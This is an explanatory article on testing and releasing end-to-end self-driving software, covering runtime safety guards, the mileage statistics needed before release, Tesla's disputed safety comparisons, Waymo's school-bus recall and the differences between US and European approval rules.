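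For each image, the model proposes four combinations of throttle and steering. Software predicts how each would move the car over a short period and checks the result against three rules. The car must drive slowly enough for the conditions, keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and start slowing for pedestrians and cyclists who have priority. A separate vision-language model examines the image to determine which rules apply. The reward for an action $a$ is

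$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} s_r + 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n} - \lVert a - a^* \rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of rules that apply, $s_r$ is +1 for a rule the action satisfies and −1 for one it breaks, $n_{\text{pass}}$ is the number it satisfies, and $a^*$ is the expert's action.

The formula weights the rules heavily. If only the priority rule applies and the expert used 60% throttle, closing the throttle worsens the imitation term by $0.6^2 = 0.36$ but improves the rule term by 2.05, because it changes a violation into a pass. Even if all three rules apply, fixing one violation improves the rule term by 0.68.

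The team tested the model offline on about 3,600 held-out CARLA images and compared three versions of reinforcement learning. The best version improved on imitation learning alone. Rule scores range from −1 (the rule was broken every time it applied) to +1 (the rule was always satisfied).

| Measure | Imitation only | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checks passed | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Safe speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 |
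| Safe distance score | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Priority score | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average throttle error | 47.4% | 19.2% |

The priority score changed a lot, but the check measures only whether the car starts to slow down, not whether it yields in time. The distance score hardly improved, perhaps because it depends on what the vehicle ahead does.

The large drop in throttle error suggests that the model hadn't finished learning to imitate when the rules were introduced. Some of the improvement may therefore come from further imitation, which the reward also encourages, but Dagda and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning with the imitation term alone. They retrained the model with one rule left out at a time. Violations of the priority rule rose from 0.0% to 6.1% when that rule was left out, but they also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule, so it is hard to credit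 each improvement to the corresponding rule.

The same checker also supplied the reward and the test results, so the tests can't reveal its mistakes. For example, the model trained only by imitation passed 43.6% of speed checks on icy roads. The researchers conclude that the expert's driving didn't always comply. But they describe collecting data only in clear and rainy weather, so the vision-language model may have mistaken wet roads for ice.

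The study supports using written rules as rewards but is weak evidence about red lights. Its rules consider the signal only when pedestrians are at the crossing, so none simply forbids crossing the line on red. The best model also braked in 38.7% of straight-driving cases, compared with about 30% for the other two fine-tuned versions, and the tests don't show how much of that braking was needless. A closed-loop test would show whether the car still makes reasonable progress.

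### What a runtime guard does

Training can make a violation less likely, but it can't guarantee that a network will never plan one. A runtime guard therefore repeats the following cycle many times a second:

1. It receives the planned path, including the speed at each point.
2. It checks the path against formal traffic rules and calculates how close the car would come to other road users.
3. If the path passes, the guard sends it to the controls unchanged.
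4. If the path fails, the guard alters it, usually by lowering the speed, or replaces it with a fallback such as braking in the lane.
5. If it has intervened, it alerts the driver and records why.

Suppose a car approaches a red light at 15 m/s and the policy plans to keep going. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 19 metres, and the car travels another 4.5 metres if the guard needs 0.3 seconds to act. A guard that waits until the car is 24 metres from the line gives the policy the most time to brake by itself, but then has to brake hard. A guard that steps in at 42 metres can brake at a comfortable 3 m/s², but it will also overrule a policy that would have braked slightly later.

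The guard can't rely only on alerting the driver. At 65 mph, a driver with the average response time in the literature needs 5.1 seconds of warning to stop, but many policies plan only four or five seconds ahead. By the time the guard receives a bad path, the car may have to respond by itself.

For following distance, a well-known check comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. It asks whether the car could avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead suddenly braked as hard as possible. The minimum safe distance is

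$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the vehicle ahead. During its response time $\rho$, the rear car may still accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

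If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the one ahead, the result is

$$15 + 0.25 + 80.1 - 56.3 \approx 39 \text{ metres}$$

This is a gap of 1.3 seconds. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the car's assumed braking is only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, the distance doubles to 79 metres. A car that always left this much space in heavy traffic would keep slowing down as other drivers moved into the gap.

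The formula also depends on accurate measurements. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, the safe distance is 95 metres. But if the guard wrongly estimated that vehicle's speed at 30 m/s, it would accept a gap of 39 metres, even though the car needs 75 metres just to brake.

A guard can use similar arithmetic to limit speed when visibility is poor. If the camera can recognise obstacles only up to 60 metres away, a car with the same response time and braking of 6 m/s² must travel at 24 m/s or less to stop in time, because $24 \times 0.5 + 24^2/12 = 60$, assuming it doesn't accelerate during the response. Such a limit might have helped in the Tesla visibility crashes, but only if the car had first detected the poor visibility.

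### The NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz design

Mercedes-Benz sells a car, the CLA, that pairs an end-to-end policy with conventional software. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which supplies the driving system, says the end-to-end policy does the core driving, while a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails.

How the car chooses between them is less clear. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the car picks whichever path is safest and most comfortable. NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq said that this is usually the end-to-end system's path. If comfort counts for enough in the comparison, the car could choose a smooth path through a red light unless it excludes illegal paths first. NVIDIA doesn't explain in its short descriptions how the car handles this.

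According to RoboHorizon, both systems run on a single NVIDIA chip and the car has no lidar. If so, a hardware fault could disable the policy and the guard together. The design announced for the new S-Class, which Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA intend for robotaxi services, separates the two more. According to Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, it will also run end-to-end and classical software in parallel. IT-Online's *At 140 years old, Mercedes-Benz unveils Nvidia-powered S-Class* (2026) adds that it will have redundant computers, as well as cameras, radar and lidar.

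Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia extended their partnership on 16 October 2026. Market Business News' *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* points out that the announcement contained no independent safety results. The CLA has a five-star Euro NCAP rating, but that covers crash protection and active safety in general, not how often the guard stops the policy from breaking a traffic rule.

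In The Business Times' *What I learned ‘driving’ a Mercedes with next-level AI* (2026), a reporter drove a CLA with MB.Drive Assist, a simpler system that also combines conventional algorithms with end-to-end models. The reporter braked and steered around a double-parked lorry because the car hadn't reacted quickly enough for their taste. One drive can't show whether a guard failed or would have acted a moment later. At other times the system switched itself off, showed an icon on the dashboard and let the car roll to a halt.

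### When the guard shares the policy's blind spot

The main objection to runtime guards is that a guard can't correct a mistake it also makes. If glare hides a red light from the policy and the guard uses the same camera, the guard may approve the path. The chance that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{policy fails}) \times P(\text{guard fails} \mid \text{policy fails})$$

Suppose the policy would run a red light in one of every 10,000 approaches, and the guard misses one red light in 100 (these figures are also invented). If their errors are independent, one violation remains per million approaches. But if the guard misses 90% of the lights the policy has missed, 90 violations remain per million. The guard's overall miss rate could be the same in both cases, so testing the guard alone would not show that it tends to miss the same lights as the policy.

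A guard can also brake when it shouldn't. If it wrongly stops the car once in 10,000 approaches, it causes 100 needless stops per million. That may be acceptable if the guard prevents 99 violations, but much less so if it prevents only ten. Braking hard for a green light can also cause a rear-end collision.

Adding different sensors can help with some failures. Radar can detect a stationary lorry in fog that blinds the camera, and lidar can confirm the shape of an object ahead in clear air. But neither sensor reads the colour of an ordinary traffic light. An independent check for red lights would need a separate camera and network, or a radio signal from the traffic light itself. A map can show that there should be a light ahead, but not whether it is red. The guard also needs a rule for when it can't find the light. Autoware's traffic-light module treats a signal it has never found as permission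 to go, which would make it a poor guard against a blinded camera.

To avoid needless braking, developers can limit when the guard may act, for example by letting it intervene only when two sensors agree, or only when the car is about to pass the last point at which it could stop. But such limits can also prevent necessary braking. In the two BlueCruise crashes, Ford's rule for avoiding needless braking at high speed kept the cruise control from slowing for the stationary cars.

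*DriveZero* tested a limited override of its teacher policy in closed-loop simulation. At each step, the policy proposes its preferred action and up to 63 alternatives. Software simulates the next five steps for each and estimates the reward that would follow. It replaces the preferred action only if the best alternative scores higher by a set margin, because a small difference could be noise. With 64 candidates, the average nuPlan score rose from 93.01 to 93.57. The score improved on five of the six tests and was practically unchanged on the sixth (89.18 before, 89.15 after).

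This is encouraging evidence that a cautious check can improve driving without constant interference, but the gain is small and the check isn't independent, because it uses the policy's own suggestions and the same observations and reward as in training. That reward contains no penalty for running red lights, so the check could approve a path through a red light even when its data clearly shows the signal.

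## Deciding whether a version is fit for release

Each time developers retrain a policy or add a guard, they have to decide whether to release the new version to customers. No single test is enough to decide this, so they tend to release it in stages, giving it control of more cars as evidence accumulates.

### From regression tests to wide release

Regression tests come first. The new version has to drive, mostly in simulation, the situations in which earlier versions failed. These situations come from scenario tests, takeovers, complaints and crashes.

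The overall pass rate is a poor criterion for release because it can hide new failures. Suppose the old version fails 250 of 5,000 scenes, and the new one fixes 60 of those but fails 35 that the old one passed. The pass rate rises from 95.0% to 95.5%, but engineers still have to review the 35 new failures one by one, because they may include running red lights while the 60 fixes are mostly to clumsy lane changes.

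Passing a test once also proves little if a policy's behaviour varies from run to run. Regulators face the same problem. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a proposed supplement to the UN rules on driver assistance that includes clarifications on the repeatability of "non-rule-based" algorithms.

In shadow running, the new version plans a path but doesn't drive. A human or the old version controls the car, and software records where the new version's plan differs from what the car does. If the car waits at a red light while the new version plans to cross the line, engineers have found a possible violation without putting anyone at risk. Ten thousand cars each driving 30 miles a day would cover 300,000 miles. But this is still an open-loop test. Because the new version never controls the car, the test can't show whether it would have recovered after braking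 slightly late.

Next, trained test drivers take the new version onto the road. They know what to look for and take over early, so their crash record is weak evidence about what will happen when ordinary owners use it.

Tesla began releasing version 15 to a small group of users, members of its Early Access Program, in late November 2026. Teslarati reports that Elon Musk planned the wide release for December. A few weeks of use by volunteers can reveal common faults, but probably not rare ones.

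Developers should write down the conditions for withdrawing a version before they release it, because afterwards people can always argue for waiting for more data. A single crash after running a red light or a doubling in takeovers per mile might be enough. Returning to the previous version brings back its faults, so it can be better to withdraw only part of the service. In November 2026, Waymo stopped driving on US freeways after California barred its cars from freeways in the state, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo's cars had entered active construction zones, and the company was still working on a remedy.

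### Why fixing one intersection can damage another

An end-to-end policy uses the same weights at every intersection, so a correction for one changes its behaviour at others. Let $f(o)$ be a score for stopping in scene $o$, with the car stopping if the score is positive. A small training step of size $\eta$ that raises the score in scene $A$ has these approximate effects:

$$\Delta f(A) \approx \eta\,\lVert \nabla f(A) \rVert^2, \qquad \Delta f(B) \approx \eta\,\nabla f(A)\cdot\nabla f(B)$$

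Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when each weight changes slightly. Scene $B$ is unaffected only if the two gradients are perpendicular, meaning that the scores depend on the weights in unrelated ways.

Suppose $A$ is a red light in low sun that the car ran, with a score of −0.2. $B$ is a green light in similar sun, with a score of −0.1, so the car correctly drives on. If the score at $B$ rises by 0.6 for every 1 at $A$, a correction that lifts $A$ by 0.3, to +0.1, also lifts $B$ by 0.18, to +0.08. The car now stops at both lights. (All these numbers are invented.)

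Developers can reduce this damage by mixing old scenes into the new training data, but this protects performance only in situations similar to those scenes. Retraining from scratch can also introduce new faults. Codevilla and colleagues found that the same data and settings could produce policies with different faults, depending on the random seed.

### How many miles without an event are enough

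Regression tests cover known failures. To estimate how often a version will fail on the road, developers have to count miles. If an event happens at a constant rate $r$ per mile, and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

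The next table applies this to three target rates. The red-light rate is invented. The major-collision rate is the one Tesla reports for its cars when driven manually with active safety features, and the fatal-crash rate is roughly the US average. The table assumes a test team with 100 cars that each drive 200 miles a day, and a customer fleet of a million cars that each use the system for 20 miles a day.

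| Event | Target: at most one per | Miles needed without one | Test team | Customer fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-light violation | 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 15 days | 22 minutes |
| Major collision | 2.1 million miles | 6.3 million | 315 days | 7.6 hours |
| Fatal crash | 100 million miles | 300 million | 41 years | 15 days |

A test team can therefore demonstrate a low rate of red-light violations before release, provided that a rule monitor records every one, including those a driver prevents by braking. The team can't do the same for fatal crashes. Customers could drive the miles needed in about two weeks, but a version that only just meets the safety target would be expected to have three fatal crashes in that time.

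The test is also hard to pass. A version that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of completing the required miles without an event. A version with half the target rate has a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of it has a 74% chance. After a single event, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the fatal-crash test would need 474 million miles. A version that fails the test may still be safe, but more miles would be needed to show it.

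All this applies to one version of the software. If an old version drove 300 million miles without a fatal crash and its successor has driven 5 million, the bound for the successor depends on how much the old miles still count. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$\frac{3}{n_{\text{new}} + w\,n_{\text{old}}}$$

If the old miles count in full, the bound is one fatal crash per 102 million miles. At a weight $w$ of 0.1 it is one per 12 million, and at zero it is one per 1.7 million. The right $w$ depends on how much has changed, so it can't be chosen from the mileage alone.

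According to release notes reproduced by Teslarati, version 15 has an upgraded vision encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features, and Tesla says that this improved the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25. If the upgrade had that large an effect, mileage from earlier versions is a poor guide to how version 15 drives. According to the notes, attention monitoring also now works more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses, but is less strict in the faster driver profiles. Drivers might therefore supervise the system differently even if its driving were unchanged.

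Pooling the miles from several versions can hide a regression. Suppose old versions had one collision per million miles over 299 million miles, and a new version has ten in its first million. The pooled rate rises by just 3%, although the new version's rate is ten times as high.

### Tesla's safety comparisons

Tesla has used its mileage to make large safety claims. Its chief financial officer reportedly said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Musk presented a chart to claim "85% less crashes". Reuters published an investigation of such claims on 28 May 2026. Its reporters spoke to nine data labellers, a former self-driving engineer and eleven outside traffic experts, according to *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*, by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which objected to Tesla's speed settings.

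Senators Markey and Blumenthal took up the findings in their June letter to NHTSA. Senator Markey's office lists four problems with the comparison:

- Tesla counted its own crashes in which airbags deployed, but used federal data on crashes after which a vehicle was towed, a broader category. If airbags deployed in half of all tow-away crashes (an invented share), a Tesla that was exactly as safe as other cars would look twice as safe.
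- It compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older and has fewer modern safety features.
- It counted a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds.
- Its data comes from the cars' own transmissions, which can fail in the most severe crashes.

Tesla reports that cars on FSD drive about seven to eight times as far between major collisions as the US average, but only about two and a half times as far as manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The smaller ratio would still be a substantial advantage, but owners choose when to use FSD, and its record improves when the driver prevents a crash.

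In 12 of the 55 steering-override crashes NHTSA examined in its older Autopilot data, the car crashed five seconds or more after the override. Tesla's five-second window could exclude crashes with a similar delay from its count if the whole system had switched off.

The senators also criticise NHTSA, whose reporting order doesn't require companies to report their mileage or traffic violations that don't involve a crash. NHTSA has described the order as an early-warning mechanism that isn't meant for comparing companies. That description is reasonable, but the gaps in the order leave Tesla's public claims without an official check.

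Tesla doesn't appear to have publicly answered the senators' points one by one. In its safety report, the company acknowledges that poor connectivity or damaged equipment can prevent it from capturing some events, and its figures for manually driven Teslas partly address the complaint about older cars. Neither addresses the objections about airbags and the five-second window.

Researchers also dispute the evidence Tesla used in Europe. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* summarises another Reuters investigation, which found that Tesla had compared FSD cars driven by its professional engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. The FSD sample covered tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, compared with hundreds of millions for the manually driven cars. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that this made it impossible to compare crash rates.

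Tesla used substitute measures such as hard braking, honking and indicator use. Hard braking is plausibly related to danger, but a car can use its indicators correctly while running a red light. Tesla notes in its study that the results aren't "causal estimates".

Musk's answer to such doubts is that waiting is dangerous too. He wrote that delaying FSD in France "will result in deaths". If FSD prevents most serious crashes, he is right, and a regulator that demands 300 million clean miles does harm. But he assumes the safety benefit that the data was supposed to establish.

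### Waymo and the school buses

A developer also has to check whether a fix still works after release. The best-documented recent case of a developer failing to do this involves Waymo's driverless (Level 4) robotaxis. Nothing public shows that they run a purely end-to-end policy, so the case is evidence about releasing and checking fixes, not about end-to-end learning.

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. On 17 October NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency thought there had probably been other incidents, because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025).

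The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. In one, the car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools reported six more cases, and videos of these show a car crossing a double yellow line at least three times, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

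Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The existing feature became dangerous only when an update changed another part of the software, and regression tests should catch this kind of failure.

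Waymo had deployed the release broadly by mid-September, and the first event it knows of happened on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo validated the fix, then installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles that already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

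This explanation may not cover every incident. Atlanta's schools counted six from May onward, and any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

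Education Week (2026) reported that the district had counted 23 violations by late January, and that its spokesperson said they had continued after the recall. NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one that shows why the remedy wasn't enough. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

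The November update had corrected the car's decisions about blocking the bus, but that wouldn't help if a human assistant told the car that the signals were off. A better regression test would have covered the whole decision process, including a wrong answer from the assistant. Five other vehicles, driven by people as far as the account shows, also passed the bus. Waymo's comparison with human drivers may be true, but poor human driving doesn't make the violation legal or safe.

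On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the remedy was adequate. It found that most of the incidents identified in its first investigation occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* gives the number of vehicles as 2,895 and quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and "received no citations since March 2026".

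Most of the incidents happened after the update, so the problem continued, but the update may still have made them less frequent. Suppose there were 30 incidents in the two months before the update and 40 in the 12 months after it. Most would have happened after the update, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 78%. NHTSA's summary gives neither the incident totals nor the number of times Waymo cars encountered a stopped bus.

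Waymo's figure also has gaps. By December 2025, police had issued only 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, while schools in two cities had reported 25 incidents, so citations can miss violations. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run. Waymo should measure violations per encounter with a school bus that has its signals on. To show with 95% confidence that the cars pass no more than one such bus in 1,000, Waymo would need 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation.

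### The 2023 Autopilot recall

Tesla's December 2023 Autopilot recall raised a similar question, although its remedy, an update with more prominent alerts and additional checks, was aimed at drivers. When NHTSA opened its query into that remedy in April 2024, it noted that owners had to opt in to part of the update and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

A company can install a software recall's remedy in every car within days, so the completion rate is an especially weak measure of the recall's success. Waymo had updated all its affected cars before it filed the recall. For Autopilot, the useful measure would have been whether drivers with the update looked at the road more and responded sooner than drivers of similar cars without it.

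### Approval before release and recall afterwards

In the United States, developers don't need a regulator to approve any of this evidence before release. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it doesn't approve new technologies in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency investigates possible defects later. No federal standard prescribes how a Level 2 system must respond to a red light or return control to the driver.

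European countries require approval before release. The main regulation for partial automation, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), entered into force in September 2024. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. RDW says the approval followed more than a year and a half of testing.

| | Traffic law | Warnings | Handover |
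|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal standard for Level 2 behaviour; NHTSA can treat violations as evidence of a defect | No set timing; NHTSA can treat late warnings as evidence of a defect | No set procedure |
| UN Regulation 171, original version | The car must be designed to follow national rules in manoeuvres it starts itself; no default setting above the detected speed limit | A warning after at most five seconds of looking away, then escalation | The driver must be able to override at any time; the car's actions must allow for reaction time |
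| Dutch approval of FSD | The driver remains responsible | Signals to an inattentive driver, then a temporary lockout | Hands may leave the wheel but must be ready to take over at once |

The UN rule on traffic law is weaker than it looks. The general duty in the table applies to manoeuvres, which the regulation defines as taking the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, so it doesn't by itself cover driving straight through a red light. The regulation also accepts that full compliance may be unachievable because national rules vary so much, and says the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". Its next paragraph warns that drivers tend to supervise a system less closely the better it is. The compensation is therefore likely to shrink as the system improves.

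A car travelling at speed covers a long distance during the warning sequence. At 65 mph, it travels 145 metres in the five seconds before the first eyes-on request. The system must intensify that request within another three seconds and tell the driver to take control within five more, by which time the car may have travelled 380 metres. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin a safe stop within ten seconds of the first escalated warning, after up to 520 metres in total.

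Under the regulation, a driver can count as attentive again after looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds. A glance that short reset the timer in the San Antonio BlueCruise crash. But the regulation also requires makers to deal with repeated short glances away from the road, and to choose a longer period if the situation demands it.

The system must "aim to" detect when it has reached its limits in poor visibility. If it does, it must stop assisting in a controllable way and notify the driver immediately. The maker must justify to the authority why any limit the system can't detect doesn't make it unsafe. Under such a rule, Tesla would have to explain an undetected glare problem before release. In the United States, NHTSA is asking about this problem after nine crashes.

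The original regulation left the section on manoeuvres that the system starts by itself mostly blank, though it already required at least three seconds' notice of them "where possible". Later amendments extend the rules, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that a UN committee adopted them in June 2026. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argues that FSD appears to go beyond even those amendments. RDW therefore used a European exemption procedure for new technology, and Tesla needs the other EU countries to endorse the approval for it to apply throughout the EU.

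### What the Dutch regulator tested

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of FSD driving in Europe. No US authority applies nearly this much scrutiny before release. The 1.8 million kilometres are enough to reveal frequent traffic violations, but they are less than half a percent of the distance the fatal-crash test above requires.

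RDW adds that nearly 40,000 Teslas drove about 24 million kilometres after the approval "without any relevant incidents". By the rule of three, the rate of such incidents is at most one per 8 million kilometres. That is useful evidence if "relevant" includes every injury crash and serious violation, but RDW doesn't define the word. The distance is also only about 5% of that needed to assess the rate of fatal crashes, and the incident record reflects the driver and the system together.

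It is unclear how much RDW relied on Tesla's data. RDW explains that it used the data after checking how Tesla had collected and analysed it, but Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* reports that RDW said it had not relied on data submitted by Tesla. RDW may have meant that it reached its own conclusions, but outsiders can't check this because, The Next Web reports, RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. The News International reports that emails obtained by Reuters show RDW proposed a less thorough review after Tesla disputed a €365,000 invoice. RDW maintains that it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently.

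RDW's claims about FSD's safety have become more modest. In April it called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of the system's strict driver monitoring, but in June it called FSD "at least as safe".

RDW emphasises that the US and European versions of FSD aren't comparable. If so, neither NHTSA's red-light reports nor Tesla's billions of US miles show how safely the European version drives. RDW has to judge that version mainly on its European record, which is one reason to welcome that it demands monthly safety reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones.

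### The undecided EU vote and China's separate standard

As of early December 2026, the EU had not decided whether to approve Tesla's self-driving system. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that a meeting to consider the system was moved to 15 December. A vote may take place then, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), which notes that Tesla now calls the product "Tesla Assisted Driving". Approval requires at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. By October, the Netherlands and seven other member states had approved the system nationally.

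ETSC reports that Sweden has indicated it may vote against FSD Supervised because of how the system handles speed limits. In its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, ETSC objects that a driver can set the system to help exceed the limit. This setting seems to conflict with the UN ban on a default speed offset, unless the exemption covers it.

The vote will affect other carmakers too. If the member states authorise FSD, the European Commission has to propose matching changes to Regulation 171, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. ETSC complains that the committee meets behind closed doors, so outside experts have no formal chance to question the evidence before it becomes the basis for a general rule.

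China is writing its own mandatory standard. A draft that its industry ministry published in September 2025 would require cars to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze. In January 2026, China's representative told a UN meeting that the standard was still in development (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, 2026). The UN record doesn't cover the standard's requirements on traffic law or handover, so it is too early to tell whether the standard will be stricter or looser than Regulation 171.

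At the same meeting, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier UN rules were safe enough before the group extended them. Norway raised a similar question and was concerned that allowing hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The chair of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments added new uses and wasn't meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. The chair of the parent group said it would welcome safety data from any delegation.
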